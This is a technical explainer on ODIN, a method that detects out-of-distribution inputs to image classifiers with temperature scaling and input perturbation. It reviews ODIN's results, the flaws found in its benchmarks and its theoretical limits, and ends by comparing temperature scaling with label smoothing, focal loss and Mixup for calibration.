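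If the size of the gradient is informative, a detector could use it directly. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) introduced such a detector, GradNorm, whose score comes entirely from gradients. ODIN uses gradients only to alter the image and takes its score from the network's output.

### Why a large step hurts

The first-order estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the step. Over a longer step the gradient changes, and the second-order and higher terms of the Taylor expansion start to matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that U1 is 10 + 3,000ε − 400,000ε² for a familiar image and 10 + 1,000ε for an unfamiliar one.

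| ε | U1, familiar | U1, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.0014 | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| 0.005 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.008 | 8.4 | 18.0 |

The familiar image has the larger gradient at the start, but its advantage disappears at ε = 0.005 and then reverses. A long step can also change which class has the largest logit, so the final score belongs to a different class from the one the step was meant to favour. Liang, Li and Srikant found that detection with a DenseNet at T = 1,000 became worse when they raised ε to 0.008.

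Even the usual step is too long for the estimate to be accurate. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, ran ODIN on four ImageNet classifiers with T = 1,000 and a step of 0.357 grey levels. They measured how far each image could move in ODIN's direction before the network's internal features departed from the linear prediction by more than 10%. The median distance was between 0.015 and 0.13 grey levels, depending on the network and the set of images. ODIN's step was longer than the image's own distance for every image on two networks, and for at least 93% of images on the other two.

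The change in log confidence had the predicted sign for at least 97.8% of images, but its median was 31% to 64% of the first-order prediction. In the first example, the predicted gains in U1 were 4.2 for the familiar image and 1.4 for the unfamiliar one. If the familiar image achieved only 31% of its predicted gain and the unfamiliar one achieved 64%, the familiar image would still gain more, 1.3 compared with 0.9. That advantage would disappear if the familiar image's gradient were only twice as large as the unfamiliar one's. The linear derivation is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect, but good detection results do not show that it is accurate.

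### The complete algorithm

To process an image, ODIN needs a trained network, a temperature T, a perturbation size ε and a threshold. It then works as follows:

1. **Forward pass.** Run the original image through the network, and store the logits and the predicted class.
2. **Backward pass.** Divide the logits by T, compute the log confidence in the predicted class, and work backwards through the network to find its gradient with respect to the pixels. The weights stay fixed.
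3. **Perturbation.** Move each pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient.
4. **Second forward pass.** Run the altered image through the network, divide its logits by T and take the maximum softmax probability as the score.
5. **Decision.** Accept the image as in-distribution if the score is above the threshold, and otherwise reject it as out-of-distribution.
6. **Classification.** If the image is accepted, return the class predicted for the original image in step 1.

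Liang, Li and Srikant write step 3 in an equivalent form with a minus sign. They subtract ε times the sign of the gradient of −log S, which is the cross-entropy loss with the predicted class as the label.

Developers can set the threshold using only familiar images, by choosing the value that 95% of their scores exceed. The perturbation doesn't change the predicted class of an accepted image, because the network predicts the class from the original image.

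The network is more likely to misclassify the familiar images that ODIN rejects than those it accepts, so rejecting them does less harm. When Liang, Li and Srikant set the threshold to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 images, a DenseNet classified up to 98.5% of the accepted images correctly, but only around 82% of the rejected ones.

The perturbation can also be used with other scores. *VMF-GOS* (2026), for example, perturbs the image in the same way and then computes an energy score instead of the maximum softmax probability.

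### The extra computation

ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass per image, while an ordinary classifier needs only one forward pass. According to *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), this makes ODIN at least three times slower, because a backward pass typically takes longer than a forward pass. Computation and power consumption also rise at least threefold.

The method also needs access to the network's gradients, so it cannot run through an online service that returns only probabilities. With ε = 0, ODIN uses temperature alone, so it needs only the first forward pass and adds almost no computation.

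### Choosing the temperature and perturbation size

Liang, Li and Srikant chose ε together with T, using the same 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset. They compared 210 combinations, pairing 21 perturbation sizes with each of the ten temperatures. When they varied the number of held-out images from 200 to 2,000, FPR95 tended to stabilise above about 1,000.

*Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this procedure produces a separate ε for each unfamiliar dataset. The original results therefore apply to a developer who already has examples of the unfamiliar images that the system will receive.

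The best ε was always small. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.0014 for six of the seven unfamiliar datasets and 0 for the seventh. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, it was usually larger, up to 0.0038, which is just under one grey level.

Software defaults vary much more. The default ε in pytorch-ood is 0.05 (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin*), about 36 times the usual DenseNet value. In the detectors library, the default is 0, which turns the perturbation off. Anyone comparing ODIN with another method should check this setting.

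The effect of a given ε also depends on whether a program perturbs the image before or after normalising it. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) used T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014 without tuning, but applied the perturbation after normalising. Normalising usually includes dividing pixel values by their standard deviation. If that is 0.225, a step of 0.0014 on the normalised image changes the original pixel values by only about 0.0003.

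### The original results

The main experiments used two convolutional networks, a DenseNet with 100 layers and a Wide ResNet with 28. Liang, Li and Srikant trained each on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from seven datasets:

- TinyImageNet, which contains photographs in 200 classes, in two versions. One used random crops of 32 × 32 pixels, and the other shrank the whole image to that size.
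- LSUN, which contains ten kinds of scene, also in cropped and resized versions.
- iSUN, another set of scene photographs, resized.
- Two kinds of random noise, Gaussian and uniform.

The best-known result is for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped TinyImageNet. Compared with plain confidence at T = 1, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%.

The Wide ResNet improved less. On the same unfamiliar images, its FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4% and its AUROC rose only from 92.9% to 94.2%. It detected these images no better than the DenseNet did, even though it was the more accurate classifier, with an error rate of 3.7% on CIFAR-10 compared with the DenseNet's 4.8%.

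Detection was harder with 100 classes. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN reduced FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet from 82.2% to 44.3%, so the detector still accepted more than four in ten unfamiliar images. The first version of the paper reported a smaller drop for the same datasets, from 82.5% to 58.2%. That version used an ε of 0.0028, compared with 0.0022 in the published version, but the slightly different baseline suggests that something else changed too.

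The first version, which used T = 1,000 throughout, failed more seriously on noise. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN accepted 99.8% of the uniform noise images and all of the Gaussian ones. Liang, Li and Srikant later tuned the temperature as well, and chose T = 1 for this network on both kinds of noise.

### How much each part contributes

In one of the original experiments, Liang, Li and Srikant tuned ODIN on one unfamiliar dataset and tested it on the others. For cropped LSUN, the best settings were T = 1,000 and ε = 0, so the results with those settings show the effect of temperature without perturbation.

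The table compares them with the settings tuned on cropped TinyImageNet, which add a perturbation of 0.0014 for the DenseNet and 0.0005 for the Wide ResNet. All figures are FPR95 for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | DenseNet, baseline | DenseNet, temperature alone | DenseNet, both | Wide ResNet, baseline | Wide ResNet, temperature alone | Wide ResNet, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
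| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 38.9% | 27.1% | 23.4% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% | 45.6% | 32.9% | 25.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% | 35.0% | 21.8% | 28.1% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% | 35.0% | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| iSUN, resized | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% | 40.6% | 28.9% | 21.8% |
| Average | 37.1% | 10.5% | 7.3% | 39.0% | 27.3% | 23.5% |

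Most of the improvement came from temperature scaling. In the best-known result, scaling alone lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 6.6%, and adding the perturbation lowered it to 4.3%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* also concludes that temperature generally improves separation more than the perturbation does. The exact contribution of each depends on the order of the two steps, since the perturbation might contribute more if it came first.

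The perturbation still gave a worthwhile improvement on four of the five datasets. On those four, it roughly halved the DenseNet's remaining average FPR95, from 11.1% to 5.7%, and cut the Wide ResNet's by about a fifth.

On cropped LSUN, the perturbation raised FPR95 for both networks. This fits the gradient measurements, because cropped LSUN was the only dataset where the DenseNet's gradients were not smaller than on familiar images. In the invented example, these images would behave more like unfamiliar image C than like A or B.

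Evidence from ImageNet is less favourable to the perturbation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) added it to a different score, AbeT, on a ResNet. Average FPR95 over four unfamiliar datasets rose by 4.58 points to 41.83%, and on three of the four, every perturbation size made detection worse.

*Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) tried several networks and settings on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images for testing ImageNet classifiers. The lowest FPR95, 76.93%, came from a network with ε = 0. The highest AUROC, 82.18%, came from a different network with ε = 0.0024. The best perturbation size may therefore depend on the measure as well as the network.

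*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that runs many detectors on the same networks, compared the full ODIN method with confidence at a temperature fitted for calibration. For an ImageNet classifier and clearly different images, ODIN's AUROC was 89.47% and the calibrated confidence's was 87.56%, a small gain for a method that takes at least three times as long to run. ODIN did worse than the calibrated confidence on images closer to the training data.

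## What ODIN assumes and where it fails

Liang, Li and Srikant got ODIN's published results by tuning the detector separately for each unfamiliar dataset it would face, but a developer rarely knows in advance what kinds of unfamiliar images will arrive.

### Do the settings transfer?

Liang, Li and Srikant answered this objection by tuning ODIN on one unfamiliar dataset and testing it on the others. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven tuning sets gave identical results on every test set, including two that contained only random noise, which anyone can generate. Liang and colleagues concluded that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant".

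The exception was cropped LSUN, for which the best perturbation size was zero. With the settings chosen on that dataset, the DenseNet's FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet roughly doubled, from 7.5% to 14.9%. That is still much lower than the 40.7% from plain confidence, so a poor choice of tuning images removed only part of ODIN's advantage.

This test covered only networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on noise selected T = 1, while tuning on every set of real photographs selected T = 1,000, so noise would have been a poor choice of tuning data for that network.

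However, Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) later tested ODIN on more varied images, adding several datasets that included handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, they report that ODIN's average AUROC on the remaining datasets depended on which one they had used for tuning.

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) built a benchmark to test for this problem. They chose each detector's threshold and other settings using one unfamiliar dataset, then measured the detector's accuracy on a different one. Half of the test images were familiar, so random guessing would score 50%.

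To show why the third dataset matters, Shafaei and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to distinguish familiar images from those in one unfamiliar dataset. It was almost perfect on new images from those two sources, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the unfamiliar images came from other datasets. ODIN has far fewer settings to overfit, and it was the best of the methods tested on larger images (64 or 96 pixels wide). Its average accuracy on them was still below 80%, and Shafaei's team judged that no method they tested was ready for use on such images.

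*OpenOOD v1.5* allows some tuning on unfamiliar images, but only on classes absent from the test. ODIN's small advantage over calibrated confidence in the paper's ImageNet test is therefore a better guide to what a developer can expect than ODIN's original results.

### Choosing the perturbation size from familiar images

*Generalized ODIN* removes the need for unfamiliar images altogether. It fixes T at 1,000 and chooses the ε that gives familiar images the highest total score after the perturbation:

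ε* = argmax_ε Σ_x S(x̃)

The sum is over held-out in-distribution images, which need no labels. The search tries six values from 0.0025 to 0.08, each about double the previous one. If the best value seems too large, the developer can halve it.

ODIN assumes that a step that greatly raises the scores of familiar images will raise those of unfamiliar images less. But the step size ε that maximizes a familiar image's score can differ from the one that maximizes the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores. In the previous section's invented example, the mean logit gap (U1) was 10 + 3,000ε − 400,000ε² for a familiar image and 10 + 1,000ε for an unfamiliar one.

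| ε | U1, familiar | U1, unfamiliar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001875 | 14.22 | 11.88 | 2.34 |
| 0.0025 | 15.00 | 12.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.00375 | 15.63 | 13.75 | 1.88 |

The score for familiar images peaks at a perturbation size of 0.00375, but the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images' scores is largest at 0.0025. Halving 0.00375 brings the difference back to 2.34, close to its maximum.

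The next table compares this version of ODIN with the original procedure, using DenseNets. All figures are FPR95.

| Training classes | Unfamiliar images | Plain confidence | ODIN, ε from familiar images | ODIN, tuned on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 52.6% | 48.1% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 43.7% | 40.8% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 59.5% | 51.3% | 13.8% |
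| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 77.7% | 40.6% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 76.3% | 36.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.1% | 64.7% | 29.4% |

On CIFAR-10, ODIN lost most of its advantage and had a lower AUROC than plain confidence on five of eight unfamiliar datasets. On CIFAR-100, it beat plain confidence on all eight, and on two of the three datasets in the table it also beat the version tuned on the target images. Such tuning should not make detection worse, so part of the difference must have another cause. The tuned figures come from a separate paper, whose networks were trained independently.

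The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that a badly chosen perturbation is worse than none. In the original transfer test, T = 1,000 with no perturbation had an FPR95 of 14.9% on resized TinyImageNet, compared with 48.1% with one here. The two DenseNets differ, but their plain-confidence results (40.7% and 52.6%) are much closer. The search in *Generalized ODIN* does not include ε = 0, so some perturbation was always applied. A developer with no unfamiliar images to tune on may do better with the high temperature alone.

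### New classes that resemble the old ones

Even tuning ODIN on the right images helps little when the unfamiliar classes resemble the training classes. Liang, Li and Srikant randomly split CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training (CIFAR-80) and 20 for testing (CIFAR-20). They also tested CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against each other because both contain similar kinds of photographs but have different classes.

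| Network | Training classes | Unfamiliar classes | FPR95, plain confidence | FPR95, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | 84.1% | 81.1% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | 82.4% | 78.4% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |

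In the first four rows, ODIN still accepted about four in five unfamiliar images. On cropped TinyImageNet, ODIN cut the FPR95 of the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-80 from 72.9% to 22.7%, so that network was not a poor detector in general.

ODIN has trouble with images like the red pepper mentioned earlier, whose logits resembled those of an apple, one of the training classes. For both pictures, the second- and third-largest logits were close to the largest. Changing T cannot separate two images with exactly the same logit gaps, because they have the same confidence at every temperature.

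The perturbation could still separate the apple from the pepper if the apple had the larger gradient. But the network probably recognises the pepper by the same features it uses for apples, such as a smooth red surface. Small changes to those features would then raise the "apple" logit by similar amounts in both pictures. Liang, Li and Srikant did not report gradients for this case, but their settings fit this explanation. For the DenseNet on CIFAR-20, the best temperature was 1 and the best perturbation size was 0.0002, a seventh of its usual value on CIFAR-10. ODIN is the same as plain confidence when T = 1 and ε = 0, so the tuned method was almost the same as using confidence alone.

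*Generalized ODIN* tests the effects of new classes and new picture styles separately. It trains a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same objects in several styles. The table gives AUROC for images that differ from the training photographs in class, style or both. The experiment again chooses ODIN's perturbation size using only familiar images.

| Test images | Classes | Plain confidence | ODIN |
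|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | New | 75.1% | 69.9% |
| Sketches | Known | 75.5% | 80.7% |
| Sketches | New | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Quick drawings | Known | 78.8% | 96.4% |
| Quick drawings | New | 80.5% | 96.9% |

ODIN did worse than plain confidence on photographs of new objects, but it detected quick drawings very well, whether or not the network had been trained to recognize the object. Here, at least, ODIN responded much more to an image's style than to its subject.

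A developer may want to reject drawings of known objects if the network classifies them badly, but if the network is supposed to recognise them, every rejection is a false alarm. *OpenOOD v1.5* tests the second case, which it calls full-spectrum detection, by counting blurred or restyled pictures of known classes as in-distribution. It reports that all current methods perform much worse in this setting.

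### Faults in the test images

If ODIN responds strongly to how an image looks, accidental differences between datasets can make it seem better than it is. Techapanurak and colleagues found such a difference in the files that accompany ODIN's code. The cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN images had a black frame two pixels wide, which covers 23% of a 32 × 32 image. The researchers measured AUROC for DenseNets with and without the frame.

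| Training classes | Cropped images | Confidence, frame | Confidence, no frame | ODIN, frame | ODIN, no frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 94.9% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 83.7% | 79.3% | 94.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 82.9% | 78.5% | 94.7% | 87.9% |

The frame made detection easier for both methods. In the first row, which matches the setting of ODIN's best-known result, the chance that an unfamiliar image outscored a familiar one rose from 1.2% to 3.3% when the frame was removed. ODIN kept most of its lead over plain confidence on the DenseNets, but on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, its lead on cropped TinyImageNet fell from 2.0 points to 0.4.

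*CSI* (2020), a paper on another detection method, reports a different fault in the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images, which contained artificial noise from incorrect resizing. The paper tests how much this noise mattered by using a score that needs no neural network. The score adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and measures how far the total is from the average for CIFAR-10 training images.

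| Unfamiliar images | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, original resizing | 95.7% |
| ImageNet, original resizing | 90.5% |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% |

On the original resized LSUN images, this simple score roughly matched the 95.4% AUROC that ODIN achieved with the 28-layer Wide ResNet. On the corrected images, it was no better than guessing. The corrected sets also contain different photographs, but the change in subjects alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

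This shows that a detector could do well on these benchmarks without recognising anything in the pictures, but it does not prove that ODIN used the noise. Food photographs, which Techapanurak and colleagues resized themselves, provide a partial check. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN raised AUROC on these photographs from 89.9% to 92.1% with a DenseNet, but lowered it from 89.7% to 89.2% with a Wide ResNet. On the original resized TinyImageNet files, ODIN had raised the same DenseNet's AUROC from 92.7% to 97.2%.

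Resizing can leave traces even when it works as intended. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) resized the same LSUN images with several standard methods and found that leading detectors' results varied widely. In *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), networks learned to identify which dataset an image came from. They were more accurate when given only the distortions from resizing than when given the images themselves, with accuracy rising from 84.2% to 88.5% for one network.

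Researchers still test detectors on small resized images. For example, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) includes both LSUN and iSUN. Anyone comparing detectors on these images should check how the files were made.

### Larger images and newer networks

ImageNet-size benchmarks have a fault that works in the opposite direction. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several datasets that researchers use as unfamiliar inputs for ImageNet classifiers. Many of the images contained objects from ImageNet's own 1,000 classes:

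| Dataset | Share of images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

A perfect detector would accept the known objects in Places, so its measured FPR95 would be above 50%. Better classifiers can be penalised more, because they recognise objects that weaker ones miss. In one example, a Vision Transformer assigned high confidence to oranges in the background of a picture of a flying fox. The benchmark counted this as an error, although oranges are a training class.

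Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a clean test set, NINCO, by checking 5,879 images individually. Many of the eleven detectors they tried on it did not consistently improve on plain confidence, so faulty test sets cannot be the only reason newer scores have performed poorly at this scale.

The number of classes also makes ImageNet difficult for ODIN. When Shafaei and colleagues moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the image size and the number of images stayed the same, but ODIN's accuracy fell considerably. The large-image results are also weak evidence that the perturbation helps. The DomainNet test did not measure its effect separately, and in the ImageNet experiments described earlier, adding it to another score usually raised FPR95. In timings by Techapanurak and colleagues, the full method took about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as a detector that needs only one forward pass, slightly less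 than the threefold estimate given earlier. A developer should compare ε = 0 with the full method before accepting the extra running time.

Most of the evidence for ODIN comes from convolutional networks. The original tests used DenseNets and Wide ResNets, Shafaei and colleagues used VGG and ResNet models, and *Generalized ODIN* used DenseNets and ResNets. ODIN relies on familiar images having larger mean logit gaps and larger gradients than unfamiliar ones, and these results don't show whether that holds in a Vision Transformer. The most informative test would run ODIN on both kinds of network with the same unfamiliar images, as *ViM* (2022) does for its own detector with a ResNet-based model and a Vision Transformer. ODIN's gains on small convolutional networks are weak grounds for using it on a transformer that hasn't been tested this way.

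### Inputs far from the training data

Even with better tuning and cleaner benchmarks, ODIN would have no guarantee. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network assigns almost 100% confidence to its predictions when inputs are extreme enough. The theorem covers networks that combine fully connected, convolutional, residual and pooling layers with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero.

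The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so the path cannot leave one and come back. There are finitely many of them, so the path eventually enters a region and stays there.
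3. In that last region, the gap between any two logits is α times a fixed slope, plus a constant. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, one logit pulls ahead of all the others without limit, and its probability approaches 100%.

The result holds for almost every x if no region has two classes whose linear functions are identical apart from the constant. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network.

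A fixed temperature delays the rise in confidence but does not prevent it. Suppose a network has ten classes and the top logit exceeds each of the others by 2α + 1.

| α | Logit gap | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 69.1% | 10.03% |
| 10 | 21 | 100.0% | 10.19% |
| 100 | 201 | 100.0% | 11.96% |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 100.0% | 45.1% |
| 5,000 | 10,001 | 100.0% | 99.96% |

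The delay helps calibration somewhat, since the input must be roughly T times as extreme to reach the same confidence, but it doesn't help detection. If ODIN accepts images with a mean logit gap above 14, then without the perturbation it accepts this input once α passes 6.5. At T = 1,000, the confidence at that point is only 10.13%, but the threshold is also 10.13%.

The perturbation does not help either. Hein and colleagues point out that it moves the input towards higher confidence. In any case, a step of fixed size can change the logits of a ReLU network by only a limited amount, while the gaps between the logits grow without limit as α increases. For any fixed T, ε and threshold below 100%, ODIN therefore accepts almost every input once α is large enough.

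Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique based on the classifier's output can identify these inputs, which goes slightly further than the theorem. A rule that also rejected logit gaps far larger than any seen on familiar images would catch the most extreme inputs, although less extreme ones could still pass. ODIN lacks this check because it has only a lower threshold.

A more important limit of the theorem is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so multiplying an image by 10 usually produces something that is no longer an image. The theorem applies more directly to unbounded inputs, such as some financial or scientific measurements. It also does not cover Vision Transformers, because attention is not linear within regions.

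Hein and colleagues tested whether the problem also occurs with real images. They multiplied random noise by the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence, set every value above 1 to 1, and measured confidence again.

| Training data | Median α | Share still above 95% confidence after cutting back |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
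| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

At the CIFAR-10 median, about 88% of the values would be exactly 1, so a typical image would be mostly white with scattered coloured specks. These are valid images that contain no object, and the networks were nearly always confident about them.

The experiment used plain confidence, so it does not show how many of these images ODIN would accept. A confidence of 95% at T = 1 guarantees only that the top logit exceeds every other by at least about 2.9, which may be too little to pass ODIN's threshold. However, the DomainNet experiment in *Generalized ODIN* tested ODIN on random noise, without any scaling. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, ODIN also accepted 94.6% of the uniform noise images.

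ODIN can't be relied on to catch images that someone has deliberately altered to raise its score, because the alterations are designed to mislead the same network that produces the score.

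## Temperature scaling compared with training for calibration

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence after training. Developers who train their own networks can instead try to prevent it by changing the labels, the loss or the images. The best-known methods are label smoothing, focal loss and Mixup.

### Label smoothing

Ordinary training gives the true class a target probability of 1 and every other class a target of 0. Label smoothing takes a small share of that probability, s, and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

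ỹ_k = (1 − s) × y_k + s/K

Here y_k is the ordinary target for class k and ỹ_k is the smoothed one. With three classes and s = 0.1, the targets for a photograph of a cat are 93.3% for cat and 3.3% each for dog and fox.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs match the targets. Here, they match when the cat logit exceeds each of the other two by ln(0.933/0.033), or about 3.3, and any wider gap raises the loss. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training inflates the logits. Label smoothing limits confidence by giving the gap a finite best value.

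### Focal loss

Focal loss keeps the ordinary labels but reduces the loss on images that the network already classifies confidently. If p is the probability given to the true class, then:

Focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

Setting γ to 0 gives cross-entropy. Larger values reduce the loss on easy images more strongly.

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
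| 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.824 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.087 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.0001 |

At 90% confidence in the correct class, focal loss is already close to zero, so raising the confidence further reduces the loss very little. But the loss reaches zero only at 100%, so focal loss slows the growth of the logits without limiting them, unlike label smoothing, which does set a limit.

Label smoothing and focal loss lower confidence even when there is no overfitting to correct. Suppose 80% of the images that look a certain way show cats and 20% show dogs. With unlimited data, a two-class network trained on cross-entropy would learn to output 80% for cat. With label smoothing at s = 0.1, it would output 77%. With focal loss, it would output 69% at γ = 1 and 59% at γ = 3. The methods improve calibration when this underconfidence roughly cancels the overconfidence that comes from a finite training set, so the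 result depends on the choice of s or γ.

### Mixup

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images. For each pair, the training program draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1, blends the images pixel by pixel, and blends the losses in the same proportion:

x = λ × x_i + (1 − λ) × x_j

Loss = −λ × ln p_i − (1 − λ) × ln p_j

x_i and x_j are the two images, and p_i and p_j are the probabilities that the network gives to their classes when it sees the blend. For a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network outputs 70% and 30%. Outputs of 99% and 1% would have a loss of 1.39.

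Mixup forces the network's probabilities to change gradually between one training image and another, so the network can't give one class nearly all the probability everywhere in between. The network can still give one class nearly all the probability on an unblended photograph.

### A fair comparison

A developer who can use temperature scaling should compare networks by their calibration after scaling, because users will receive the scaled network. Comparing a scaled ordinary network with an unscaled regularised one (trained with a method that restrains its confidence) does not show whether scaling would also have helped the regularised network.

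Comparing both networks before scaling can be just as misleading. Suppose two networks each sort images into two classes. Both classify 95% of an easy group correctly and 65% of an equally large hard group. The confidences in this example are invented.

| | Ordinary network | Regularised network |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before scaling, easy and hard | 99.99% and 86.5% | 85% and 75% |
| ECE before scaling | 13.2% | 10.0% |
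| Best temperature | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| Confidence after scaling, easy and hard | 95% and 65% | 87.3% and 77.2% |
| ECE after scaling | 0% | 10.0% |

The regularised network looks better calibrated before scaling, but its logits differ too little between easy and hard images, so no single temperature can correct both groups. The ordinary network is more overconfident, but its logits are all too large by the same factor of 3, so dividing them by a temperature of 3 corrects the error.

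### The case for correcting after training

Minderer and colleagues found this reversal with label smoothing. They trained versions of EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing and tested each version on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Before scaling, the best-calibrated networks had always been trained with smoothing, though the best amount changed with the severity. After they fitted a temperature to each network on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

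Minderer's team concluded that label smoothing shifts confidence much as a temperature does, but without fitting the size of the shift to data. They recommend training without label smoothing and applying temperature scaling afterwards. They also suspect that label smoothing explains why another family of networks, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on clean images and better calibrated on corrupted ones, where its accuracy fell to match its low confidence.

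Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) ran a broader comparison in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a smaller convolutional network on news articles in 20 classes. They compared cross-entropy against label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty, which adds to the loss a small constant times the sum of the logits' absolute values. The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs.

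| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, before | 3.03% | 1.84% | 1.85% | 1.01% |
| House numbers, after | 0.72% | 1.35% | 1.22% | 0.80% |
| CIFAR-10, before | 6.43% | 2.72% | 2.93% | 3.00% |
| CIFAR-10, after | 0.95% | 2.54% | 2.71% | 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100, before | 19.53% | 2.27% | 8.07% | 2.34% |
| CIFAR-100, after | 1.35% | 1.37% | 3.92% | 2.14% |
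| News articles, before | 20.82% | 5.85% | 13.31% | 3.82% |
| News articles, after | 3.11% | 5.22% | 2.71% | 3.77% |

Before scaling, cross-entropy was the worst choice on every dataset. After scaling, it had a lower ECE than the alternative in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Two of those 11 were practically ties, with label smoothing on CIFAR-100 and with focal loss on house numbers. The exception was the L1 penalty on news articles.

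The fitted temperatures were between 1.82 and 4.18 for the networks trained on cross-entropy, but between 0.76 and 1.48 for the others, so scaling changed their confidence only slightly. With focal loss, the temperature was below 1 on three of the four datasets, which means the loss had made those networks underconfident.

The result also held with histogram binning instead of temperature scaling. Cross-entropy had the lowest ECE on all four datasets, although several margins were small. It also kept its advantage when Wang and colleagues varied the size of the calibration set.

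Wang's team chose the strength of each method by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the lowest ECE on the test data before scaling. This makes the regularised networks' calibration before scaling look better than it is. It may also make their calibration after scaling look worse, because the strength that works best alone is probably too high for a network that will be scaled. The main comparison used focal loss with γ = 5, but in a later experiment on the news articles, focal loss with γ = 1 did better than cross-entropy after scaling.

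### Losing the difference between easy and hard images

Wang and colleagues suggest that regularised training erases information that temperature scaling needs. To test this, they recorded the epoch in which the network learned each training image, meaning that it classified the image correctly from then until the end of training. Networks usually learn easy images first, so a late epoch indicates a hard image.

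They then compared the largest logit for images learned at different times. With cross-entropy, these logits covered a wide range and partly separated images learned early from those learned late. Label smoothing and the L1 penalty confined the logits to a narrow range, where the groups overlapped. This resembles the regularised network in the invented example, whose confidence was 85% on easy images and 75% on hard ones, while its accuracy was 95% and 65% respectively.

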